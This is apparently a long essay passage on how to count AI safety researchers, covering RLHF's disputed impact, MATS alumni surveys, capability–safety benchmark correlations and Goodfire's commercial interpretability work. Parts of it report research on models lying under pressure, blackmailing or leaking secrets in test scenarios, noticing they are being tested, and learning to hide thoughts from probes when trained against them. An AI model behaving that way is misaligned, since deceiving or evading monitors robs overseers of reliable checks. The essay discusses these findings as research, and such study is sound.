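The same disagreement came up in 2022 in the comments on *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why*. A reader listed academic groups missing from the overview, including some with few ties to the AI safety community, such as Aleksander Madry's at MIT and Percy Liang's at Stanford. The reader admitted that these groups' papers might not explain their relevance to catastrophic risk, but thought safety researchers should be able to work it out.

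Someone who had spent about two hours on such papers and websites replied that it was easy to summarise the research but hard to tell why people had done it. Another commenter answered that a lot of relevant work isn't motivated by catastrophic risk, and that some of it is more relevant than work that is. This commenter urged the community to evaluate research by its technical content instead of its motivation, partly so that research funding could grow.

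Several people in the thread explained why content is hard to judge, though nobody argued for ranking work by motive. One thought that authors should explain why their work matters for safety, just as machine-learning researchers already have to explain why readers should care about their papers, and suggested blog posts for anything that doesn't fit in a paper. Another worried that researchers can fool themselves about how promising their own work is, which makes an outsider's assessment valuable. A third said that even in the groups with closer ties to the community, a paper may come from a mix of an interesting problem, a student's preferences and some thoughts about safety, which outsiders can't easily separate.

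The two-hour experiment is only one person's experience, but it supports the content criterion as a practical way to sort papers, because the reader could identify the topic but not the motive. A funder who supported only people with the right motive would have to interview applicants or guess their motives, and might reject useful work from people who never mention catastrophe.

### Who writes safety papers now

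*We Should Prepare for a Larger Representation of Academia in AI Safety*, a forum post by a doctoral student at the University of Amsterdam, predicted that public interest would bring academics into the field faster than it expanded safety organisations. Its evidence was modest: one member of the Amsterdam faculty wanted to design a course that included scalable oversight, and four others were reading about existential safety.

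Conference papers fit the prediction. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* checked safety papers for links to a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. In 2019, 5 of the 9 papers had such a link. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers it could check had one, or 16%. The number of papers without a link rose from 4 to 804. The search missed an estimated 10% of affiliations, but correcting for that would raise the 2026 share to only about 17%.

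Not all of these 804 papers are by people with other aims, since funding and affiliation are unreliable signs of motive. But counts based on safety organisations now miss most of the safety papers at these conferences, even under a fairly narrow definition of safety.

An author's motive is seldom clear from the paper. *Whose Safety?* found that 78% of ethics papers referred to direct harms to society, but just 11% of safety papers did. An author can worry about such harms without mentioning them in an abstract, but anyone sorting papers by stated concern would have little evidence to use.

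Academic incentives are one reason to expect that many authors have other aims. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* quotes David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, as saying that until recently most academics considered alignment "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, now calls safety a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments. According to Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, demand for supervisors has pushed some language researchers towards the kind of interpretability that safety funders favour. They write of its appeal, "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." People who join for these reasons may do excellent work, but they add much more to a count by label or topic than to a count by motive.

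Commenters on the Amsterdam student's post expected academic research to favour near-term problems, because conferences select for methods that demonstrably work or theories that explain something already observed. One predicted that most of this research would do little to prevent extinction, but that 0.05% might prove critical because academia is so large. That share of ETO's roughly 56,000 safety articles would be 28 papers. Even someone who thinks very little of the average paper could want a count by subject matter, if only to know how many papers to search.

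Companies probably contribute more than they did when Leech wrote. Leech cited an estimate that companies produced about 10% as many AI papers as academia. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) divided the credit for each paper on generative AI among its authors' institutions. From January 2020 to March 2025, the academic institutions it covered received credit for 438 papers on safety and reliability, and the companies for 255, or 58% as many. These papers made up 14% of the academic total for generative AI and 20% of the corporate total. The 58% is only roughly comparable to the 10% Leech cited, which covered all AI research.

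There is much less evidence about whether safety researchers use what others publish. *What holds AI safety together?* mapped co-authorship across 200 prominent safety papers, written by 1,815 people from 2015 to 2025. Elite universities were the best-connected institutions, while the big AI companies mostly worked among themselves. Fewer than 10% of the authors had several affiliations across these papers, but they made up over 60% of the quarter of authors who did most to connect the others. Most of them had changed sector in mid-career. Such people could carry methods between places, though the map doesn't show whether they had worked on safety before they moved. The study's researchers chose the papers by hand, and a reader suspected that universities looked central partly because safety fellowships recruit mentors from them.

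*Mind the Gap!* found a sharper division between safety and ethics. Among authors with at least two papers, 73.5% of safety specialists' collaborations were with other safety specialists. Researchers with other aims could still contribute a lot to safety indirectly, because ethics is only one of the neighbouring fields and people can use a method without working with its inventor.

Citations would be a more direct test, but no published study seems to have traced them between safety papers and mainstream machine learning. Both mapping projects avoided citations because they are hard to interpret. An author may cite a paper to build on it, to dispute it, or because everyone else cites it. Transformer reports a complaint from language researchers that newcomers to interpretability tend to "reinvent" existing methods. If that is common, some relevant academic work goes unused because the people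 who need it never read it. A survey could ask safety researchers which results from outside the field they used in their last paper, and how long they would have needed to produce those results themselves. The answers would be the first real evidence about SL.

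## Safety-motivated researchers whose work advances capabilities

Some people who want to prevent an AI catastrophe do work that makes AI more capable. They count as safety researchers under the intent criterion, but may not under the content criterion. The best-known example is RLHF, which safety researchers developed and AI companies adopted because it improved their products.

### How RLHF works

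A model that has only learned to predict text makes a poor assistant. If someone asks it for a soup recipe, it might continue with five more requests for recipes, because lists of requests are common online. RLHF trains it to give the kind of answer people want.

The model writes several answers to the same request, and people choose the ones they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict these choices. It gives each answer a score, and a standard formula turns the scores into a probability:

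chance that people prefer A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If A scores 3 and B scores 1, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is about 88%. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for differing too much from the original model, because without it the language model might learn to produce strange text that scores well but that nobody would like.

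People rate answers slowly, but a reward model can score millions of them. RLHF also works for qualities that are hard to define, such as tact, because people only have to recognise them. RLHF helps a company that wants a pleasant product as much as it helps a researcher who wants a harmless one.

### Why safety researchers developed it

Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 and defended that decision in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He thought the simplest plausible way to align AI was to have people rate a model's actions by their likely consequences, then train the model towards the highly rated ones. He expected simple versions to run into trouble because consequences are hard to judge and a model might behave well until it was too late to correct it.

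Christiano wanted to work on fixing these problems. But before 2017, most machine-learning researchers he talked to thought training on expensive human judgements was impractical, so they weren't interested in how it might fail. He hoped a working version would change their minds. He considered simulating the feedback, but his manager, Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, persuaded him that feedback from real people would be more convincing.

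Geoffrey Irving joined OpenAI in 2017, planning to start with RLHF and then move on to debate. His team finished its first RLHF project on language models in 2019. Christiano later took over the team, which improved the method until it seemed ready for products, and some members left to work on those products. Within a few years a safety project had become product development, which didn't require anyone's motives to change.

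Christiano still thinks the work on RLHF was worthwhile. He argues that researchers would struggle to persuade others to study the failures of a method nobody has built, and that they learn more from a real system than from arguments about an imaginary one. Debate and several other proposals also build directly on RLHF. He adds that a safety community that avoided everything commercially useful would have little engineering experience when it needed to put its ideas into practice.

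### The case against RLHF

The strongest criticism came in the comments from Oliver Habryka, who helps run LessWrong. As an argument that RLHF did more harm than good, it needs four premises:

1. RLHF was responsible for much of ChatGPT's success.
2. That success brought a lot of money and competition into AI.
3. Without safety researchers, companies would have adopted RLHF much later or not at all.
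4. The resulting loss of time to prepare for dangerous AI outweighs the benefits of RLHF.

Habryka argued that RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model. Christiano replied that the underlying models had improved a lot between the two. He thought ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was a free, convenient assistant and people hadn't noticed how good language models had become. He also thought training on examples of good conversations would have worked about as well as RLHF.

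Microsoft's Bing chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, soon became notorious for hostile replies, and outsiders guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Habryka called Sydney "economically unviable" and took this as evidence that companies needed RLHF. Others thought Microsoft had simply trained it badly, since it repeated itself in ways that older models without RLHF didn't. One commenter suggested that RLHF does little to improve good answers but a lot to prevent terrible ones, which matters more to a company deciding whether to release a product. This seems plausible and would explain why Christiano saw only modest differences in ordinary comparisons.

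Habryka estimated that ChatGPT brought about $10 billion of extra investment into AI. Christiano found this unreasonable until he learned that Habryka put total AI investment at $200–500 billion, which made the increase only 2–5%. They still disagreed about how much ChatGPT sped up the arrival of powerful AI. Christiano estimated 1–4 weeks and Habryka 8–16, partly because Habryka expected a disproportionate share of the extra money to go towards building general AI. Habryka attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF, so by his estimates RLHF brought powerful AI at least 4–8 weeks closer.

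Christiano guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI forward by "a few days". That figure covers one person's contribution, so it isn't directly comparable with the estimates for ChatGPT.

The two also disagreed about whether someone else would have developed RLHF. Christiano believed John Schulman's team had built ChatGPT, and thought Schulman would have done something equally good anyway. Habryka answered that Schulman was also motivated by safety and might have stopped if someone had argued forcefully enough that RLHF removed an obstacle to commercial AI. The only other lab Habryka knew of with its own RLHF system was Anthropic, where many of the same people worked.

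Another commenter argued that if companies would have developed RLHF anyway, the safety researchers made no difference, and if not, they did harm by advancing capabilities. Christiano replied that doing something earlier or differently has real effects, and that people have to weigh the harm against the benefits. He is right about the logic, but the benefits also depend on timing. If companies would have adopted RLHF two years later, safety researchers gained only a two-year head start on studying its problems.

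Christiano's own concession makes that head start look less valuable. He had expected methods such as debate to start working on fairly small models, but underestimated the necessary size by a factor of about 100. Researchers could therefore have worked on something else while others developed RLHF. He also thought the strongest case for harm was against safety-motivated people's help in training language models, rather than their work on RLHF.

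Even a real delay might not have helped much. Christiano argued that if progress had been slower, people would have kept underestimating AI, and progress would have been more sudden once they realised their mistake. He also argued that most useful safety work will happen when systems are closer to being dangerous. A commenter replied that it would be better still for people to agree not to rush at that point. Christiano's argument therefore depends partly on how much coordination is possible, which neither of them could show.

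The dispute doesn't affect a count by intent, because both sides accept that Christiano wanted to make AI safer. But if researchers are counted by effect, he might have contributed to safety or set it back, depending on questions that two well-informed people couldn't settle.

A content count depends on how narrowly it defines alignment. RLHF is one step from scaling in Ngo's grid, so most cutoffs would exclude it. Christiano himself doesn't think progress on RLHF automatically means progress on alignment. He favours research with a clear argument that it addresses important failures, such as answers that people can't judge or mistakes too rare to appear in training. By that rule, a researcher who uses RLHF to detect subtle lies would count, but not one who uses it to make a chatbot more charming.

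### Four kinds of person

Like RLHF researchers, people who measure dangerous capabilities do work that mixes safety with capabilities. They test, for example, whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon. Their tests can warn governments and developers, but a good test of hacking ability could also help a developer train a model to hack better.

Other people build more powerful models at a company they trust, because they think a careful developer should stay ahead of reckless ones. Others take a capabilities job to gain skill or influence they hope to use for safety later. *Any recommendation to the juniors on where/how to gain career capital* gives some support to this plan, since it describes AI companies using their existing engineers to fill many roles that put safety measures into products. But the plan only helps if the person eventually moves to safety work, and a good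 salary and interesting colleagues can make that harder.

The table assumes that the researcher sincerely and mainly wants to prevent a catastrophe:

| Kind of work | Researcher's aim | Project's aim | Content criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety method that also raises capabilities | Counts | Counts | Depends on the definition |
| Measuring dangerous capabilities | Counts | Counts | Usually counts |
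| Building models at a "careful" company | Counts | Counts only if the project includes the company's wider strategy | Doesn't count |
| Capabilities job for skill or influence | Counts only if future plans qualify | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |

Counting by the employer's aim would treat all four alike, because everyone at a company, including the sales team, would count if it exists to make AI safe, and nobody would if it exists to make money. A funder's aim can be just as broad. In *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving describes the team's remit as increasing the talent "aiming to prevent" global catastrophes. Someone who builds models with that aim could fit the description.

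The choice of which harms qualify mostly affects whether people who develop methods are counted. Someone who uses RLHF to stop a chatbot insulting customers counts if any harm qualifies, but not if the harm has to be catastrophic. How strong the motive must be matters more for model-builders, who often have other good reasons to take the job. Suppose 1,000 engineers build models at companies they consider careful, and preventing catastrophe is the only reason for 5 of them, the main reason for 50 and one reason among several for 300. Accepting the weakest motive would add 300 people to a count, about half of McAleese's total for technical safety staff.

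The counterfactual test can give conflicting results for model-builders. An engineer who would have become a doctor if not for AI risk counts if the test asks what the person would otherwise have done. The same engineer doesn't count if the test asks whether the work would otherwise exist, because the company would probably have hired someone else to build the same model. Hilton's rules avoid this conflict by requiring direct work on existential risk, but they would exclude most model-builders and people gaining experience, however sincere they were.

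### Where graduates of safety programmes go

MATS, the programme that pairs newcomers with mentors, has the most detailed published data on how many people take these jobs. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (2024) reports how 72 alumni of the programme's first four cohorts described their current work. 49% chose "working/interning on AI alignment/control", and 29% were doing alignment research independently. Only one person (1.4%) chose "working/interning on AI capabilities".

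MATS first reported 7% for capabilities, but corrected the figure because two of the five people had finished the programme too late for the survey and two others had answered too late. The rate could be higher among people who didn't answer. A response rate of 46% implies about 157 alumni, so if ten of the 85 who didn't answer had capabilities jobs, the overall share would be back to 7%.

MATS alumni chose their own labels. MATS said that those on safety teams at big AI companies generally chose alignment, and that some chose capabilities as well. In another copy of the MATS analysis, one person who chose capabilities described working on the "Pretraining team at Anthropic", and another described working with "AI safety-boosting startups" at an incubator. A count by subject matter might well put the second person under safety.

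A later survey makes the distinction even less clear. MATS broke down answers from 106 alumni surveyed in the third quarter of 2025, and its figures by cohort imply that about 95% were at an "AI safety org" and about 81% at a "frontier lab", a company that builds the most advanced models. At least three quarters therefore fell into both categories. Either MATS counted the big AI companies as safety organisations, or some of its data is wrong. Its written summary gives a lower range for safety organisations, 50% to over 80%. MATS doesn't separate safety teams from teams that build models, so its figures can't show how many alumni work on capabilities. It also warns that successful alumni were more likely to respond.

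In an invitation to apply for its summer 2026 programme, MATS said that about 80% of its alumni work directly in AI safety or security. If that share holds for all 446 fellows it had trained by then, roughly 360 people do such work. The other fifth may include capabilities researchers, but also students, civil servants and people who have left AI.

Motives are no easier to separate than job titles. One graduate in the 2024 survey, who was about to join a safety team at Anthropic, gave useful alignment work, engineering experience, career capital and savings as reasons. The graduate would be working on a safety topic with a safety motive, but a rule that required safety to be the only motive would exclude them.

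### Separating safety from capabilities by measurement

These jobs would be easier to classify if there were an objective test of which work improves safety and which only improves capabilities. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) looked for one in the benchmarks that researchers use to compare models. They were worried about people presenting ordinary capability improvements as progress on safety, which is what the title refers to.

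A model's capabilities score summarizes its results on 12 capability benchmarks, which cover subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. The score is a weighted sum of those results after they are put on a common scale. Principal component analysis of several dozen language models' results gave the weights that made the sum vary most between models. The score captured about 71% of the variation among chat models.

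They then ranked the models by this score and by each safety benchmark, and compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation. A value of 100% means the two rankings are identical, −100% means one is the reverse of the other, and 0% means they have no consistent relationship. Ren and colleagues treated anything below 40% as low. For comparison, scores on two American school mathematics tests, the SAT and the ACT, have a correlation of 81.5%.

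About half of the safety benchmarks had high correlations. MT-Bench, which estimates how much people would like a model's answers, had 78.7%, and TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, had 81.2%. Developers can therefore raise these scores simply by building a more capable model. But several topics had benchmarks on both sides of the line:

| Topic | Closely tied to capabilities | Not positively tied, or only weakly |
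|---|---|---|
| Ethics | Recognising moral considerations: 82.2% | Avoiding harmful behaviour in text games: −49.9% |
| Resisting attacks | Tricky reading questions: 81.5% | Prompts written to bypass safeguards: −31.4% |
| Bias | Questions with enough information to answer: 76.8% | Questions without enough information: −37.3% |
| Calibration | Brier score: 95.5% | Calibration error: 20.1% |

The calibration figures show especially clearly why a paper's topic isn't enough to classify it, though they compare each measure with accuracy on a single test. A model is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose one model is always 50% confident and right half the time, while another is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time. Both have a calibration error of zero. But the Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, is 0.25 for the first and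 0.09 for the second (lower is better). Two papers on calibration could therefore measure quite different things, depending on which score they use.

This is a problem for any content count that relies on broad topics. ETO would probably include work on every row of the table, but a rule that excluded whole topics because of a high correlation would also lose useful research. Ren and colleagues also criticise "safety by association", where people accept research as safety work because a safety team or a famous safety researcher produced it, and the affiliation proxy has the same weakness.

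But a high correlation doesn't prove that research on a benchmark is only capabilities research. The correlation describes differences between models, while a safety researcher usually wants to know what a technique does to one model. For instance, the Brier score can be a reasonable way to compare two calibration methods on the same model. Ren and colleagues accept this, but argue that once a benchmark becomes popular, researchers often ignore conventions such as using the same model.

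A negative correlation also doesn't prove that safety is separate from capabilities. Ren and colleagues found a correlation of −87.5% between capabilities and safety scores on a test of knowledge useful for biological weapons. The correlation was negative because they gave models lower safety scores for more correct answers. Scoring correct answers positively would make it 87.5%. They reasonably conclude that companies can't improve this safety score just by building more capable models. But the test mostly measures capability, as someone who studies dangerous capabilities would expect.

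Spearman's correlation also ignores the size of differences, so it is the same whether the best model beats the worst by one point or by fifty. The paper says that benchmarks with a high "slope" are especially open to misuse, but a reader of *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (2024), a summary of the work, noticed that the methods section never explains the term. The study also left out transparency and some other areas because they lacked well-established benchmarks, so it can't classify much of today's interpretability research.

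Later work has tried to separate measures of safety from measures of capabilities more cleanly. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes honesty from accuracy by asking models factual questions neutrally, then giving them a reason to lie about the same facts. A model counts as lying if its answer under pressure contradicts the belief it expressed earlier, even if that belief was wrong. Across 27 models, training compute correlated positively with accuracy (87.3%) but negatively with honesty (−59.9%).

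The result suggests that honesty doesn't simply improve as models grow. The negative figure may exaggerate the decline, though, because a model with no consistent belief can't count as lying. Small models probably know less, so some of their apparent honesty could come from ignorance.

*PropensityBench* (2025) tested how readily models would use dangerous capabilities when working as agents, and found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and general capability. It measured capability with LMArena, a leaderboard based on which answers people prefer. Ren, Basart and colleagues had used an earlier version of the same leaderboard to measure alignment, so researchers don't even agree on whether some benchmarks measure capability or alignment.

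The relationship between capability and safety also varies with the choice of models. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, compared scores on knowledge tests with two kinds of safe behaviour. More capable models behaved less safely in fictional scenarios that tested for blackmail and leaking secrets, but the correlation weakened from −0.44 among 21 models to −0.16 among 40. Adding models raised the correlation between capability and resistance to jailbreaks from 0.08 to 0.34. The samples were too small to show that either change was real. In a separate comparison of two safety benchmarks, an apparent trade-off among seven models (a correlation of −0.64) disappeared among 18 (0.02).

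Wang and colleagues also found that models from different developers could have similar knowledge scores but quite different safety scores. Something other than the knowledge these tests measure must explain the gap, and it may include deliberate safety work. A content count could reasonably give more weight to research that improves safe behaviour without depending on a more capable model. Someone would still have to read the research, because a benchmark measures a finished model, and many people with different jobs contribute to each model.

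## Interpretability research done for commercial reasons

Companies also do safety-relevant research because it helps them make money. Interpretability is an example, because a method that detects dangerous models can also detect faulty products.

### How an interpretability method works

When a language model processes text, each layer produces long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers look for patterns in these numbers that match something a person can name, such as whether the model is making up an answer.

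One simple method starts with answers that people have already checked. Suppose a tiny model has only three activations, which average (1, 2, 0) when its answers are correct and (3, 2, 1) when it invents them. Subtracting the first list from the second gives (2, 0, 1), a direction that leads from correct answers to invented ones. A new answer's score is the sum of its activations, each multiplied by the matching number in the direction:

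score = (2 × first activation) + (0 × second) + (1 × third)

Correct answers score 2 on average and invented answers score 7, so a score above 4.5 suggests that the answer is invented. An answer with activations (2.5, 4, 1) scores 6, so it gets a warning. Researchers call this kind of detector a probe.

A high score doesn't prove that the model uses the direction. Invented answers might be longer, for example, and the probe may be detecting length. Researchers check this by changing the activations and observing the model's output. Subtracting half the direction from (2.5, 4, 1) gives (1.5, 4, 0.5), which lowers the score to 3.5. If the output changes from an invented answer to "I don't know", the direction probably influences the model's behaviour. If nothing changes, the probe may have found only a correlation. Such correlations can be misleading. According to *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and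 Wiegreffe, 2024), many early probes, without proper controls, seemed to extract more information from random representations of words than from trained ones.

Once a direction passes this test, a developer can use it to monitor the model by checking each answer's score, or to steer the model by adjusting its activations as it generates text.

Single neurons are harder to use because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Many researchers therefore train a second model, a sparse autoencoder, to break activations into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Some now think neurons are easier to read than they look. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports Nick Cammarata's finding that a neuron responding to both cars and cats was detecting a V shape they share. Chris Potts of Stanford University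 called Cammarata's broader argument little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings.

### Why companies want the same results

A bank could use the probe for invented answers to stop its chatbot from quoting fees that don't exist, and a safety researcher could use the same method, unchanged, to study whether a model internally distinguishes its true statements from its false ones.

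Debugging also serves both commercial and safety purposes. In September 2026, the non-profit AI institute Ai2 described how the company Goodfire had traced unwanted behaviour in a language model to individual training examples and tested fixes that kept the other benefits of training. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* gives the example of a version of ChatGPT that flattered its users. Flattery annoys customers, and it could also make an AI adviser dangerous. OpenAI's testers had felt something was off before the release, and better tools might have helped them find the cause.

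Sequoia Capital's *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, an interview with Goodfire's chief executive, lists further uses, including safety compliance, customisation, explaining decisions, and removing political bias from models trained abroad. Interpretability can also help with scientific discovery. If a model predicts a disease better than doctors can, working out how it does so might teach them something about the disease.

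Even a basic finding can serve both safety and commercial purposes. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) summarises Goodfire's evidence that switching off the weakest 92% of neuron activations in a language model raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. Someone monitoring the model would have far fewer activations to examine, and an engineer might see it as a way to make the model cheaper to run.

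### Goodfire

Eric Ho, Dan Balsam and Tom McGrath founded Goodfire in June 2024, according to Contrary Research. It is a public benefit corporation, a company that commits to a public purpose as well as profit. Goodfire calls safety "fundamental to our mission", and its stated mission is to build "the next generation of safe and powerful AI". That mission covers capabilities as well as safety, and Goodfire doesn't mention catastrophe in it.

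Goodfire has raised at least $200 million. Its *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* names Anthropic among the investors and describes the company's main product, an interpretability platform called Ember. SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026) reports a further $150 million in February 2026, at a valuation of $1.25 billion. Goodfire's *Our Series B* lists Microsoft, the Mayo Clinic and the Arc Institute, a biology research organisation, as partners.

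Goodfire has 29 FTE in McAleese's 2025 list. Its team includes founding members of the interpretability groups at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, professors on leave, and engineers from companies such as Palantir.

Of eight papers that Goodfire listed from late January to early May 2026, four are about how language models behave: inventing facts, reasoning for show, picking up bad habits in training and noticing when they are being tested. Three are about genetics, Alzheimer's disease and new materials, and one presents a general mathematical technique. If staff time were split evenly across the eight papers, a count that included only the four on language models would include about 15 of Goodfire's 29 FTE.

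The Alzheimer's paper shows how hard it can be to classify research by topic. ETO excludes the use of AI on problems that exist independently of AI but includes work on explaining models. Goodfire found new biological signs of Alzheimer's by working out what a biological model had learned, so the paper fits both the excluded and the included category. Including it and the genetics paper would raise Goodfire's total to about 22 FTE.

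### The dispute over training

Most interpretability research examines a model without trying to change how it learns. Goodfire also wants to control what a model learns during training. In Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, McGrath gives the example of a model that trains on arithmetic written in pirate slang and learns both the arithmetic and the slang.

Each training example produces a gradient, which shows how changes inside the model would affect its error. Goodfire estimates how much of this change involves each feature:

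effect on a feature = average over the text of (feature's activity × overlap between its direction and the gradient)

Automatic labels then show which of the affected features concern arithmetic and which concern pirates, so a training algorithm could keep the first group and drop the second. Simply deleting the pirate directions from the gradient doesn't work, because the model learns the slang another way.

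Critics call training on interpretability "the most forbidden technique". *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* explains the worry. If a developer penalises the bad thoughts it detects, the model may learn to have the same thoughts in a form the detector misses. The developer would then have a dangerous model that passes its safety test. The post leaves open whether choosing among features avoids this. One person replied that it would only work if people could correctly interpret every feature, and that they can't.

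Goodfire's main evidence comes from training a model to invent fewer answers. A probe reads a frozen copy of the model and supplies the reward, so the trained model can't earn reward directly by changing its own activations, although it could still learn to write text that misleads the copy. Goodfire says the method halved the rate of invented answers and that the probe still worked on the trained model. It also suggests training with interpretability methods that need little compute and saving different, more compute-intensive ones for testing. McGrath concedes that this protects less if all the methods rely on the same assumptions.

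Neel Nanda, who runs Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, defended this research in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*. He argues that developers already train models against imperfect measures of good behaviour, and that a model's internals might show whether it behaved well only because it detected that it was being observed. He doesn't know whether using the technique on leading models would do more good than harm. He is more worried about retraining the probe about every 100 steps, which could eventually produce a model that no probe can read. A critic answered that AI companies tend to adopt useful techniques unless somebody has proved them harmful, so this one could spread before anyone knew whether it had ruined the tests.

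Nanda also expects to learn useful things about safety from people who do this research purely to improve capabilities. If he is right, the effect criterion would include some work that the intent criterion leaves out. Sincere safety researchers could also be making models harder to check, if the critics are right. The dispute hardly affects a content count, since both sides agree that the topic matters for safety.

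Critics also suspected that Goodfire planned to sell its training methods to the leading AI companies. Nanda thought this would be a poor business, since about five possible customers paying at most $25 million each would bring in at most about $125 million, a tenth of Goodfire's valuation. One critic replied that it was hard to see where else the profits would come from. Nanda described training on interpretability as one of several directions and "not crucial to their profitability", and said McGrath had confirmed this. In a LessWrong thread, *themanxloiner's shortform*, someone asked why Goodfire didn't promise to have no such customers. Goodfire answered that it might want to sell them monitoring tools, and that if it found a good way to deploy its training methods, it would want to use it.

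By November 2026 Goodfire was working with one of those companies, OpenAI, whose *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named it as one of four outside assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI's description of the job as "training run monitoring, debugging, and alignment", mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers. He thinks it looks a lot like contract work.

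The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported that OpenAI's leaders had spoken to Goodfire several times while OpenAI staff were trying to understand security breaches that the company's AI had caused. Goodfire reportedly turned down a sale because it thought it could be more valuable if it didn't sell, and Mowshowitz invites readers to draw conclusions about its motives. The refusal is weak evidence of those motives, because founders who cared only about money might well have sold at about four times the February valuation, but they might also have expected a higher price later.

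### A label that sorts people by community

University researchers were studying the internals of language models before most safety researchers took an interest. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, natural language processing (NLP) researchers were publishing studies of how models represent linguistic structure by 2016 and started a popular workshop on the subject in 2018. Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, introduced the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020 for research on image models. When Olah's former OpenAI colleagues turned to language models at Anthropic in 2021, NLP researchers already had similar goals and methods.

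Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four meanings of "mechanistic interpretability". In the narrow technical sense, research is mechanistic if it finds causes inside the model, as the steering test does. In the broad technical sense, any description of a model's internals qualifies. The narrow cultural sense covers research from the community that formed around Olah's work and AI safety, while the broad cultural sense covers all interpretability research.

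Suppose an NLP researcher changes a model's activations to find out how it matches verbs with subjects, and an alignment researcher describes some activations without testing what they do:

| Meaning of "mechanistic" | NLP researcher's causal test | Alignment researcher's description |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow technical | Counts | Doesn't count |
| Broad technical | Counts | Counts |
| Narrow cultural | Doesn't count | Counts |
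| Broad cultural | Counts | Counts |

The two narrow meanings of "mechanistic interpretability" give opposite results. When Saphra and Wiegreffe sort papers by community, they look at whether the lead authors entered the field through the alignment community or have close ties to NLP interpretability. The narrow cultural sense of the term therefore depends on researchers' community rather than their topic. They cite a popular guide by Nanda that classed a technique called activation patching as mechanistic but put a well-known paper that used it outside the field. The guide credited that paper with the technique, although other researchers had used it two years earlier.

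Some cutoffs on Ngo's grid include mechanistic interpretability but not concept-based interpretability. If a content count classified papers by these labels, much of the result could depend on the authors' social circle.

Many NLP researchers have started using the label because it helps to attract students and grants. If 200 more adopted it, a count by label would rise by 200 even if none of them changed their research or aims.

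### An interpretability team inside an AI company

Nanda's team at Google DeepMind has been unusually explicit about why it does interpretability. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which it published in December 2025, explains that the team has moved away from trying to reverse-engineer models completely. The team now looks for problems that matter for making AGI go well and measures its progress on proxy tasks, which are smaller problems that stand in for the real ones and can be tested today.

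The team recommends trying simple methods first, such as prompting, steering and probing, and designing new ones only if those fail. It still allows curiosity-driven research, but with a time limit and a proxy task at the end to check whether the results are useful. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) gives an example from Anthropic, where simple steering worked better than more complex methods in research on whether Claude Sonnet knew it was being tested.

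The approach gives outsiders better evidence of motive than most research does, because they can ask why the team chose its proxy task. A task about hidden goals suggests concern about misalignment, while one about customer complaints would suggest an interest in building a product. But many tasks, such as detecting invented answers, are consistent with either motive.

It also makes the content criterion harder to apply. If prompting solves the problem, the team may finish a project without looking inside the model, and that project would count as safety research but not as interpretability.

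Some researchers think the approach is too narrow. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* doubted that Newton or Darwin could have predicted how their theories would change the world, and argued that the most important breakthroughs seldom come with a plan for their use. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that research judged by performance on a task will favour whatever improves the score, even if it doesn't improve anyone's understanding of the model. If these critics are right, scientists with no safety plan could contribute more than a team that checks every project against such a plan.

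### Classifying the three groups

The university group in this comparison is a typical NLP group that studies how language models represent grammar, mainly out of scientific interest. The intent rows show whether the work is meant to prevent catastrophe, and the counterfactual row shows whether the work depends on someone's concern about catastrophe.

| | Goodfire | DeepMind's interpretability team | University NLP group |
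|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher's intent | Varies from person to person | Probably counts for most | Mostly doesn't count |
| Employer's intent | Counts only if a partial aim is enough | Depends on whether the employer is the team or Google | Doesn't count |
| Counterfactual test | Much of the work probably fails | Unclear | Mostly fails |
| Topic | Half to three quarters of the sampled papers count | Counts | Counts under a broad definition |

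The two ways of counting differ most clearly for the university group, whose work qualifies by subject matter but mostly not by motive. Its field existed before the safety funding arrived, which is good evidence that most of the work would have happened anyway. Some newer projects may depend on that funding, and comparing the group's topics before and after its first safety grant would help identify them. A narrow subject-matter criterion could still exclude research on grammar if nobody can explain how it would help control a dangerous model.

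The DeepMind team's change of direction is evidence of its intent. People who mainly enjoyed reverse-engineering would have had less reason to give it up when other work looked more useful for safety. But the statement doesn't establish every member's motives, and Google may fund the team partly because it wants reliable products. Internal budget documents could settle the counterfactual test if they showed whether product teams would pay for the same research. The team's project list would also show how often it chose a safety problem with no obvious commercial value.

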